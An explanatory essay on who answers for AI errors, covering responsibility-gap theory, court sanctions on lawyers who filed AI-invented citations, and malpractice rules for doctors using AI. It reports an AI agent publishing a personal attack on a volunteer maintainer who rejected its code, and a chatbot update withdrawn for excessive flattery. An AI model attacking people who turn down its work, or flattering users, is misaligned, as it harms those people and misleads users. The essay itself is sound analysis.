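Suppose the chief pharmacist had accepted this role before the hospital installed the software. After the death, the board could ask her what tests she had ordered and whether she had seen earlier failures, and it could suspend her. That would restore the threat of a personal penalty and much of the explanation, but only if she had the power to refuse the software or switch it off. Without that power, she would merely be the nearest person to blame. If she had done everything a careful person could, she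 would not deserve retribution, but she could still owe the family an account because she had promised one.

Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some gaps are welcome. That is more plausible for a dilemma with no good answer, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed, than for a question with one correct answer, such as how strong a bag of saline should be. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of the disagreement about these gaps to an older dispute over how much reactions such as resentment matter to responsibility, which better software will not settle.

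### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a proof that full accountability is impossible for some groups of people and AI systems. They give each member of a group, human or machine, a share of the responsibility for an outcome, and they set four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only members who causally affected the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
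- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share is more than trivial.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a physician, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such loop. Let *Λ* be the autonomy, from 0 to 1, of the least autonomous AI system in a loop with humans. Autonomy is how often the system acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

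In the model, no member of the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *Λ*. The shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *Λ*), which reaches 1 only if

*Λ* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*.

With three members, the limit is two-thirds. If *Λ* is 0.7, each member can carry at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves at least a tenth of it with nobody. The medical example is far below the limit, with a *Λ* of 0.175. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 groups, and the results matched the theorem's predictions. They acknowledge that the simulation tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

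The foreseeability condition is hard to accept. The worker who skips the $100 check knows there is a 2% chance that an error will follow. Under this condition the worker can bear at most 2% of the responsibility for the error, and nobody else was involved who could bear the other 98%. The conditions therefore conflict even for one careless human, with no AI and no loop. Negligence law avoids this problem because liability depends on whether a careful person would have guarded against the risk, even if harm was unlikely. A driver who runs a red light probably won't hit anyone, but can be liable for all the damage if they do. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the conditions are always compatible below their limit, but in their proof they assume that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, and the lone worker's foresight is only 0.02.

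The model also assigns shares of responsibility only to individual people and AI systems, so the hospital cannot be held responsible as a single body, which is the usual solution when many people contribute to an error. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that assigning responsibility to groups might restore full accountability. Because the limit rises with *n*, a larger loop makes it easier in the model to allocate all the responsibility, whereas in practice more contributors usually make it harder. The theorem is better evidence against a strict rule about foresight than against holding anyone accountable for AI.

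### What AI professionals think

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, also argue that some gaps are impossible to close, but they rely on published research and interviews instead of a proof. They used 15 academic papers to draft a list of conditions that can make accountability unachievable, then refined it by reanalysing 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 in technical jobs, seven in law and seven in work that combines technical and social questions. The final list has 20 conditions, such as responsibility spread over several companies, or a person who is formally in charge but has no authority to intervene.

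Two of the conditions came up only in the interviews. Some professionals assumed that nobody can punish an AI system; one engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". Others neither knew of nor had contact with the standards meant to govern their work. The second finding is more useful, because a standard cannot deter engineers who have never heard of it.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied their list to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. One OpenClaw agent had offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

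Nguyen and colleagues had picked an extreme example, though, and they accept that this may partly explain the high count. The original interviews were also about AI accountability in general, and one researcher coded all the transcripts. The study shows which obstacles professionals recognise, but it cannot show how often victims are left with nobody to pursue. Nguyen and colleagues think new rules or incentives could remove most of the conditions, except for an AI system's inability to experience punishment or remorse. For that, they suggest making humans liable regardless of fault or restricting where the system may operate.

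### Whether an AI system can be disciplined

The matplotlib agent posted an apology, then immediately went on submitting code to other projects. Its apology was no evidence that it would behave differently, whereas a manager can treat a worker's apology as some evidence of change, because the worker has a reputation to protect and will remember the episode.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers whether punishing sophisticated military robots could make sense. For the systems that now replace workers, the nearest thing to punishment is training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a system's outputs and adjusts the system to make low-scoring outputs less likely. This can reduce errors in the kinds of cases the developer thought to score, and perhaps in similar ones, but it works differently from deterrence. A pharmacist who fears losing his licence takes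 more care before anything has gone wrong, and tries to avoid even mistakes that nobody has made yet. Some lawyers have proposed making AI systems legal persons, which might let victims collect compensation but would not by itself make the software less prone to error.

*Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots give better answers when users threaten them, a practice that Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said tends to work. Several models answered hard multiple-choice questions with and without a line that threatened the model or offered it a tip. Neither threats nor tips generally made a significant difference to the overall score. Answers to some questions got better and others got worse, and a user could not easily have predicted which.

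The models in that experiment are now old, and a multiple-choice test does not measure whether a system skips a tedious check. Still, the models clearly differed from Washington's teachers, who improved once the threat of dismissal was credible. A model threatened in a prompt has no job to lose and no earlier dismissals to learn from.

### Fixing every copy at once

An employer can still get rid of whatever made the error, and that may be easier with software than with a person.

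| Response | Who usually decides | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The employer | One worker in one job | The worker may make similar errors elsewhere |
| Change of supplier | The deployer | All the deployer's own tasks | Other customers keep the flawed system |
| Rollback to an earlier version | The developer | Every copy of the withdrawn version | The earlier version's errors come back |
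| Retraining | The developer | Every copy that gets the new version | The new version may fail in new ways |

When the Cleveland hospital dismissed Cropp, its other pharmacists worked as before, and he made further errors at another pharmacy. If a developer corrects how its software reads saline labels, every hospital that installs the update gets the correction. An update can spread flaws in the same way, and the developer can withdraw it just as quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days because it had made the model excessively flattering.

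Changing suppliers is the sanction closest to dismissal, because the developer loses revenue. It deters the developer only if customers find out about errors and can leave easily. Rollback and retraining may prevent the next error without much loss to anyone. They also leave the decision with the developer, whereas a pharmacy board could remove Cropp whether or not his employer agreed.

### One shared flaw against a thousand separate errors

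Suppose 1,000 workers each do one task a day and get it wrong 0.5% of the time, like the careful worker in the example. If their errors are independent, they make five a day on average. They make 12 or more in a day about once every 190 days, and more than 15 about once every 40 years.

Now suppose software does all 1,000 tasks. On 199 days out of 200 it makes no errors, and on the remaining day a flaw makes it get every task wrong. It also averages five errors a day.

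| | 1,000 independent workers | Software with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 5 | 5 |
| Average daily cost at $20,000 an error | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Errors on the worst day in 200 | About 12 | 1,000 |
| Cost of that day | About $240,000 | $20 million |

A firm with $5 million in assets and insurance could pay for the workers' worst day many times over. On the software's bad day, the firm could pay only a quarter of the damages, and the victims would bear the rest. This limit also weakens the firm's incentive to prevent such days. If victims can never collect more than a quarter of their losses, the $100 check saves the firm only $75 per task (0.015 × $20,000 × 0.25), so the firm skips it even though it is legally liable for the full loss.

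The example is deliberately extreme, and a flaw that ruins every task is easy to notice. If staff stopped the software after 20 errors, it would average one error every ten days, far fewer than the workers make. Slow or hidden harm is more dangerous, because the software may repeat the same error for months before anyone realizes the cases are connected.

A flaw can also do damage without causing a large number of errors on any one day. Suppose the software misreads an unusual label that appears on one bag in 200. It makes about five errors a day, like the workers, but a second copy of the software checking its work misses all of them. Two workers who each missed one wrong bag in 200, independently of each other, would both miss only one in 40,000. Real colleagues are less independent, since they share training and tend to trust each other, as Cropp trusted his technician. For a second check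 to be useful, a hospital therefore needs a checker that fails on different bags, which could be a person or software built differently.

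## Court penalties for AI-generated legal filings

The usual error in AI-generated court filings is a hallucination, false content that an AI system presents as fact, such as an invented precedent or a made-up quotation from a real one. Anyone with a legal database can discover within minutes that a cited case does not exist, and the judge can then penalise the lawyer who signed the brief. This makes court filings the clearest test of whether a human signatory works as a safeguard.

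### What the signature promises

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a paper filed in an American federal trial court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer must believe this after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so signing without checking breaks the rule, though making a losing argument does not. The judge can fine the lawyer, strike out the brief, make the lawyer pay the other side's fees or alert the licensing authorities, but the penalty must go no further than deterrence requires. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility. If the opponent asks for a penalty, the lawyer can avoid one by withdrawing or correcting the paper within 21 days. Appeal courts have separate rules with a similar signature requirement.

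The duty of candour comes from the profession's ethics rules. A lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct any false statement already made. A lawyer who cites a fake case believing it is real may have broken Rule 11, but breaks the duty of candour only by learning the case is fake and not telling the court.

In 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) applied lawyers' existing duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, and each state and court sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand the limits of the tools they use and check the output. A firm's managers "must establish clear policies" on AI, as quoted in *Damien Charlotin's Hallucination Tracker, Read Like a Risk Manager* (2026), a guide from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. How much checking is enough depends on the tool and the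 task, which gives a careless lawyer some room to argue that they did enough. Few of the lawyers in the cases below could make that argument, because they had checked almost nothing.

A court that suspects an invented citation usually orders the lawyer to "show cause", or explain why the court should not impose a penalty. In Bovens's terms, this is the stage at which the forum, here the court, asks questions. Several lawyers harmed themselves more by how they responded to the order than by what they had filed in the brief.

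### From a $5,000 fine to an indefinite suspension

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched the case with ChatGPT and wrote a brief citing precedents it had invented. Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief after reading it for "flow" and grammar, without looking up any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers replied in March 2023 that they could not find seven of the decisions. Neither man withdrew the brief. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, they sent excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up.

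In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel fined the lawyers LoDuca and Schwartz and their firm a joint $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He sanctioned them for how they had behaved, not for using ChatGPT. Castel wrote that poor research alone would have been merely unreasonable, but LoDuca had made no inquiry at all and had lied about a holiday to gain time, while Schwartz had looked for one of the cases, failed to find it and said nothing. The record "would look quite different", he wrote, if they had come clean in March.

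Judge Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his order as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the two main American legal databases then added the fake opinion's text, with working links, and took a few days to remove it.

Later in 2023, Colorado lawyer Zachariah Crabill was suspended from practice. He had realised before a hearing that his motion cited fake cases, but he did not tell the judge and falsely blamed a legal intern. According to Vaquill, the suspension was for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days, with the rest on hold during two years of probation.

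The leading English decision, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, came in June 2025. A junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim, and a judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI. The High Court did not believe her account and held that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison. It chose not to start them, partly because of her inexperience and partly because of doubts about her training and supervision, but it referred her to the barristers' regulator. In a second claim heard alongside hers, a solicitor had cited 18 non-existent cases after relying on his client's AI research. The court referred him to his regulator as well.

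American penalties then grew. Joanne Couvrette sued her brothers for $12 million over control of the family's Oregon winery, according to the ABA Journal. Her lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. They gave no explanation when this came to light, and later deleted the fake cases while leaving the statements of law in place, which the court called a cover-up. In December 2025 the judge fined the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, under a formula from an earlier Oregon case, at $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation:

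15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500.

The judge added the opponents' legal fees in March 2026, bringing the total to $110,204.38. As of October, that was the largest penalty involving a lawyer in Vaquill's count of American cases. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, reports that the judge remarked on Brigandi's "total lack of remorse". The judge also permanently dismissed Couvrette's claims because the evidence suggested she had helped produce the fakes.

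In February 2026, a federal appeal court fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other misstatements (Elrod, 2026, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*). The appeal was itself about a penalty, which a trial judge had imposed on another lawyer at her firm for suing without investigating the facts. Hersh blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", but the court checked the case summaries on the sites she named and found none of the quotations there. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility.

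Elrod's court, the Fifth Circuit, had earlier considered making filers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text. It dropped the idea after lawyers and judges commented that existing rules already covered the problem. Florida's Supreme Court took the other view in May 2026 and began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit removed Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with 40 years in practice and a clean record, from an appeal after finding errors in his AI-assisted briefs. Judges had noticed that the file name of his brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI tool from the owner of Westlaw, one of the two main legal databases. Howe had let a member of staff generate the draft and had then spent six hours on it himself. He cited real authorities, but the briefs included three false quotations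 and misstated two of the Sixth Circuit's own decisions. The court thanked Howe for telling the truth when challenged, but refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. His client, whom he was representing at public expense, had to wait for a new lawyer to start the appeal again.

The most detailed ruling so far is the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). A California immigration firm employed unlicensed law graduates to write its briefs. Mike Sethi signed one that cited two non-existent cases and attributed false quotations to two real ones. He told the court that the fake cases were "typographical errors". His colleague William Rounds told the judges three times at the hearing that nobody had used AI, then conceded within minutes that somebody might have. The court fined each man $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months.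 It attributed the severity of the penalties to their "repeated failure of candor" and wrote that an honest correction at the start might have led to lighter ones.

The firm's clients had won their appeal anyway, so they had no loss to claim in a malpractice suit, but the court could still penalise the lawyers.

Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended attorney Arleesha Wilson on 24 November 2026. Wilson had cited four non-existent cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. When a federal judge asked for copies, she filed 1,395 pages that did not include them, and she admitted only under questioning at a contempt hearing that she had used AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) shows that the fake cases were a small part of her troubles. The complaint covered five client matters, and she owed more than $647,000 in court judgments,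 including $625,000 to a couple whose dispute with a roofer she had neglected and a $7,500 penalty for the fake cases, about 1% of the total.

Wilson had agreed to pay that $7,500 at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. A fine has little effect on someone who cannot or will not pay it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who gave his opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect their fees. A lawyer can be suspended whether or not they can pay, which is one reason a licence matters even where the fines are small.

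### How much honesty is worth

Judges have said repeatedly that concealment raised the penalty, and the cases mostly bear them out.

| Case | Errors in the filings | Response when challenged | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building* (Oregon, 2025) | 2 fake cases | Prompt admission and voluntary remedies | None |
| *Farris* | 3 false quotations, 2 misstated cases | Full admission in the first reply | Removal from the case, no pay, referral |
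| *Fletcher* | 16 false quotations, 5 other misstatements | Blamed public databases | $2,500 |
| *Mata* | At least 7 decisions the opponent could not find | Stood by them and filed fake opinions | $5,000 |
| *LNU* | 2 fake cases, several false quotations and misstated cases | Blamed typing errors and denied AI use | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
| *Couvrette* | 15 fake cases, 8 false quotations | No explanation, then a partial deletion | About $110,000 and loss of the case |

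The number of errors explains little about the severity of the penalties. Hersh made more errors than Sethi but kept her right to appear in court. Honesty does not explain everything either, since Howe arguably fared worse than Hersh, who misled the judges and paid $2,500. The law firm Kegler Brown (2026) compared *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and observed that appellate courts agree on the duty to verify but disagree on how harshly to enforce it.

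Six cases also cannot separate the effect of dishonesty from the effects of other factors that tend to accompany it. A lawyer who lies to a judge may have been more careless from the start, and one who confesses early may never appear in a published decision. The judges' opinions in *Mata*, *Fletcher* and *LNU* are better evidence, because each court indicated that the outcome would have been different if the lawyer had promptly admitted the same errors.

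Lower penalties for lawyers who admit their errors matter because heavy penalties otherwise give lawyers a reason to hide them, and lawyers have no equivalent of the promise that protects pilots who report themselves. Rule 11's 21-day period for withdrawing or correcting a filing offers similar protection, but only when the opponent asks for the penalty. A lawyer who discovers a fake case that nobody else has noticed must still choose between admitting it, which is certain to be embarrassing, and hoping nobody finds it. Staying silent can look attractive because opponents may not point out fake cases, as the Attorney General's lawyers did not in *LNU*.

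In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another Sixth Circuit case, two lawyers challenged the inquiry itself by disputing the court clerk's authority to issue the order to show cause, according to Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*. The court fined them $15,000 each and made them pay their opponents' fees and double costs.

### Dividing the blame within a team

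The Ninth Circuit found that the breach occurred when the filing was signed and submitted, regardless of who or what wrote the draft. This addresses much of the problem of many hands, because the court can start with the person who signed. Sethi argued that his staff were supposed to check the citations and that the firm banned AI, but the court replied that he alone had signed the filing.

A lawyer who did not sign a filing can still be penalised for his own conduct. The court fined Schwartz alongside LoDuca because he wrote the brief, and Rounds was suspended for six months for what he told the judges. The court did not penalise the graduates who wrote Sethi's briefs. Like the technician in the Cleveland pharmacy, they had no licence to suspend. The companies whose tools generated the fake citations did not have to explain themselves in any of these cases.

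Responsibility is harder to assign to local counsel, whom out-of-state lawyers often need to appear in court and who may see a brief only hours before it is due. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken the ethics rules over AI-invented authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Couvrette's local lawyer, however, had to pay 15% of the opponents' fees for the tainted briefing, or more than $14,000, after the court warned him to take a meaningful part in the case and found that he had not, as UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports.

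The two rulings are easy to reconcile because one man accepted responsibility and the other had ignored a warning. However, they leave unclear what a local lawyer with only an hour to review a filing must do. If a lawyer can avoid a fine by accepting responsibility afterwards, the local signature provides someone to answer for errors but does little to prevent them.

Courts can also penalize supervisors and firms. In April 2026 a federal judge in California fined Lenden Webb $1,001, mainly for failing to supervise the colleague who had filed the fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) calls this rare. California lawyers must report court penalties of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, so the fine was, perhaps by design, just large enough to require a report. In Chicago, a state judge ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the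 law firm $49,500 after a brief for the city's housing authority misrepresented the law 14 times. Making the firm pay more makes sense if the aim is to change how it works, because the firm decides how much time its lawyers get for checking.

Sometimes there is no innocent party to compensate. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides cited cases that AI had invented. The judge removed all four lawyers and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from the district's courts for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

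### Errors by the government and the courts

Government lawyers are bound by the same rules when they sign filings. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a challenge to the military health plan's drug coverage, the claimant noticed that a federal attorney's brief contained invented quotations and misstated court holdings. The court checked and agreed. The attorney, Rudy Renfer, no longer held the post when the court issued its order.

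Judges also sign documents that other people draft. In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi withdrew and replaced an order that, according to the defendants, named parties, quoted statutory language and relied on declarations, none of which existed. The same month, defence lawyers in New Jersey alerted another federal judge to errors in an opinion. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court* describes both incidents.

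The two judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity in Mississippi, and an intern had used ChatGPT in New Jersey. Both judges described new checks in their chambers. When Sethi pointed to his own subordinates, the Ninth Circuit called it "no excuse", but Grassley could not fine or suspend the judges. A litigant cannot sue a judge for damages over a ruling, complaints of misconduct go to other judges, and only Congress can remove a federal judge from office.

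There is a reasonable case for treating judges differently from lawyers. Judges could not decide disputes independently if every disappointed party could seek to have them fined, and the losing side can ask for a correction or appeal. But corrections and appeals work only if somebody notices the error. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer without catching that it relied on cases that did not exist. The wife appealed, and in 2025 the state's Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

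### People with no licence to lose

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. On 12 October 2026 it held 2,184 decisions, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill downloaded the American entries and counted 587 that involved lawyers and 885 that involved people representing themselves.

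Rule 11 also covers self-represented litigants, because an "unrepresented party" who signs a filing makes the same certification as a lawyer. They can lose the case, be fined or have to pay the other side's costs, but they have no law licence to lose, and judges tend to be lenient with them. A copy of the database from late January 2026 lists 25 American cases from the preceding two weeks in which self-represented litigants had relied on hallucinations. Sixteen ended in a warning and one in a $500 fine. Of the 18 cases involving private lawyers in the same period, five ended in a warning, and the others included referrals to the bar and a $7,000 costs order. The sample is small, and some of the cases were still open.

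Leniency is fair to a litigant who cannot afford a lawyer and has no training in checking precedents, but the opponent must still pay to have the fake cases found. One such opponent, the insurer Nippon Life, has sued OpenAI instead.

### Whether the penalties work

Willison counted 116 cases in the database in May 2025 and recalled an earlier hope that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. The total was 912 by late January 2026 and had more than doubled by October. Among American lawyers, Vaquill counted 4 cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem was "getting worse—not better", despite news stories, training sessions and warnings from judges.

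The case counts don't show whether the penalties have failed, because nobody publishes the number of filings that lawyers wrote with AI. The 2026 count runs to about 10 October, when Charlotin had last updated the database. At that pace, the year would end with about 465 cases involving American lawyers, or 2.25 times the 2025 figure. The number of cases per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by a quarter if lawyers filed three times as many of these documents as in 2025, but more than doubled if they filed the same number.

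Detection is probably improving as well. In 2023, a puzzled opponent exposed the fake citations in *Mata*. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, and automated citation checkers are widely available, including one that Charlotin developed. Better detection can raise the number of reported cases even if lawyers have become more careful. The UNC Law Library's review notes that the known cases are only those in which someone was caught and the court wrote about it. In *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting*, Oliver Roberts argues that Congress should require federal courts to report every AI-related penalty. That would improve the count of penalties, but the number of AI-assisted filings would still be unknown.

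Repeat offenders offer a narrower test of whether penalties deter, because they have already received one. Riana Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found five lawyers who appeared more than once. One appeared in four cases within 30 days, which may only mean that he had filed all four documents before the first judge objected. Hersh is a clearer example. In June 2025 a judge found that she had acted recklessly in another matter but declined to fine her, trusting that she had learned "the importance of diligence and candor". She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later. Her case proves little about other lawyers, but it suggests that a reprimand without a fine is a weak deterrent.

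Pfefferkorn also found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. She points to overwork and limited support at such firms. The 90% figure would be easier to interpret alongside small firms' share of all court filings, which is also large. If time pressure is the main cause, fines will prevent fewer errors than an inexpensive, reliable way to check filings.

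In Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers had a dollar figure above $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking that all 20 exist might take 20 minutes, or $100. Reading them closely enough to confirm what each one decided might take five hours, or $1,500. If an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of bringing a $3,000 penalty, the lawyer's expected loss is $300. The fine alone would then justify looking the cases up but not reading them closely.

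| Check | Cost to the lawyer | Expected loss from a $3,000 fine | Expected loss if exposure also costs $20,000 in lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up all 20 cases | $100 | $300 | $2,300 |
| Read all 20 cases | $1,500 | $300 | $2,300 |

The 10% and the $20,000 are invented, and the comparison generously assumes that each check removes the whole risk, but it still shows why publicity and suspension may deter more than fines do. Elrod describes a shift from fake cases towards false quotations and misstatements of real ones, which a quick look-up will not catch. The comparison fits this shift, but better AI models would cause the same shift even without court penalties, because they invent fewer cases.

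It is uncertain how often current legal research tools make such errors. Courts keep citing figures from Magesh and colleagues, who tested products from the owners of Westlaw and Lexis in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, including answers that cited a real case for a claim it did not support. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit knew of no newer independent data and acknowledged that the rates might have fallen. The field changes quickly, so these two-year-old figures are a poor guide to the tools lawyers use now. If the tools have improved a great deal, fake citations could start to fall even if lawyers check no more than they did before, so a decline would not prove that the penalties had worked.

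## Malpractice when a professional uses or ignores AI

A judge can fine a lawyer for an invented citation even if it harmed nobody, but a patient or client who wants compensation has to show that the professional fell below the standard of care. AI complicates this because a doctor might fall short by following its wrong advice or ignoring its correct advice. Courts have decided very few cases of either kind, so lawyers mostly reason from older cases about other tools.

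### How courts set the standard of care

American doctors must give the care that a competent doctor in the same specialty would give with the resources available (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*). In a malpractice suit, each side pays its own medical experts, and a jury decides whom to believe. The experts' main evidence is usually customary practice. However, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards asking what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances.

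English judges now decide these cases without a jury, using a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors would have done something else. The patient in *Bolam* suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy after the hospital gave him no relaxant drugs and did not hold him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions, and the hospital won.

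*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. A child had died after doctors did not insert a breathing tube, and the House of Lords found the expert opinion defending that choice logical enough. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that English law needs this requirement because, if custom alone set the standard, doctors would be safe using an outdated method but would risk a lawsuit whenever a better one failed. Under *Bolitho*, a judge can find that the accepted practice is out of date.

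Judges also rely on clinical guidelines, especially those of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and equipment. A doctor who follows NICE guidance normally has strong evidence of reasonable care, and one who departs from it should be ready to explain why.

### Following or rejecting the software's advice

Price and colleagues use the example of a woman with ovarian cancer for whom standard care is 15 mg of the drug bevacizumab per kilogram of body weight every three weeks. Suppose the hospital's software recommends a dose and the doctor must decide whether to give it. For simplicity, suppose also that only two doses are possible, the standard one and a higher one, and that the wrong one always injures the patient.

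| | The software is right | The software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor follows it** | No injury, so no claim | Injury. The doctor is probably liable if the software recommended the higher dose, but not if it recommended the standard one |
| **The doctor rejects it** | Injury. The doctor is probably liable if the software recommended the standard dose, but not if it recommended the higher one | No injury, so no claim |

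If the patient is injured, liability depends on which dose the doctor gave. The standard dose is what competent colleagues would have given, whether or not the software recommended it. A doctor who gave the higher dose needs experts to defend that choice, and the software's recommendation may not be enough to justify it.

Malpractice law can give doctors a reason to make worse decisions. Suppose the software recommends a higher dose for 100 patients and is right about 90. A doctor who always follows the advice injures ten patients and could be liable to all ten, while a doctor who always rejects it injures 90 and is probably liable to none. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes a warning from Price and colleagues that doctors may reject better advice "in some cases to patients' detriment". Sara Gerke, one of those colleagues, told Medical Economics (2025)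 that the safest way to use AI for now is as "a confirmatory tool". A doctor who uses it only to confirm decisions gains little from it in cases where its advice is better than the doctor's own judgment.

The 90 injured patients would face an accountability gap, though not an entirely new one. Patients have always gone without compensation when customary care turned out to be wrong for them. Unlike earlier patients, these 90 would have records showing that the right dose was on the doctor's screen.

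It is less clear how strongly the rule affects doctors, since they seem to respond only weakly to the size of awards. But they appear to respond more to what courts expect of them, so a standard that discourages useful advice could still do harm.

### When it is reasonable to rely on AI

In some diagnostic tasks, software now does better than most doctors. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of doctors, and mixed groups of people and AI did better still. Berz's question is whether better average performance obliges a doctor to use such software or to follow its advice. Berz argues that it does not, unless four conditions hold:

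- Regulators have approved the software, and the doctor is using it for its intended purpose.
- A body such as NICE has endorsed it.
- Doctors could learn about its training data and limits before they adopted it.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it gave this particular result.

For the last condition, Berz imagines a screen that shows which features of a tumour drove the risk estimate, how uncertain the estimate is and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. Once all four conditions hold, a doctor who does not use the software or rejects its advice should have a reason. The patient's refusal or evidence that the software performs badly on similar patients would be enough, but general unease would not.

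Whether a doctor is negligent in relying on AI also depends on the circumstances. Berz describes a doctor who uses a tool for detecting brain tumours and orders no further tests when it finds nothing. The patient has a tumour, and the delay causes irreversible harm. If NICE had endorsed the tool, the doctor's reliance on it would normally be reasonable. It could still be negligent if the patient's history pointed to a tumour, or if nobody had tested the tool on similar patients.

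The most doubtful part of this framework is the requirement to explain each result. Berz accepts that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials, because they trust the standards the trials had to meet. If a good trial showed that patients did better with an AI tool, it is unclear why a doctor should also need a reason for every output. Berz replies that a good average can hide poor results for minorities or people with rare conditions. That is a strong argument for publishing results for each group, but explaining one patient's scan would not show that a group fares badly. Berz also points out that software can beat the average doctor without beating the doctor in the dispute. But few doctors know how they compare with the average, and negligence law uses a common standard partly to avoid measuring each defendant's ability.

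Berz covers diagnostic software but not generative AI, such as the chatbots doctors may consult about a difficult case. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by Clyde & Co, a law firm that advises healthcare providers and insurers, recommends that doctors record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it.

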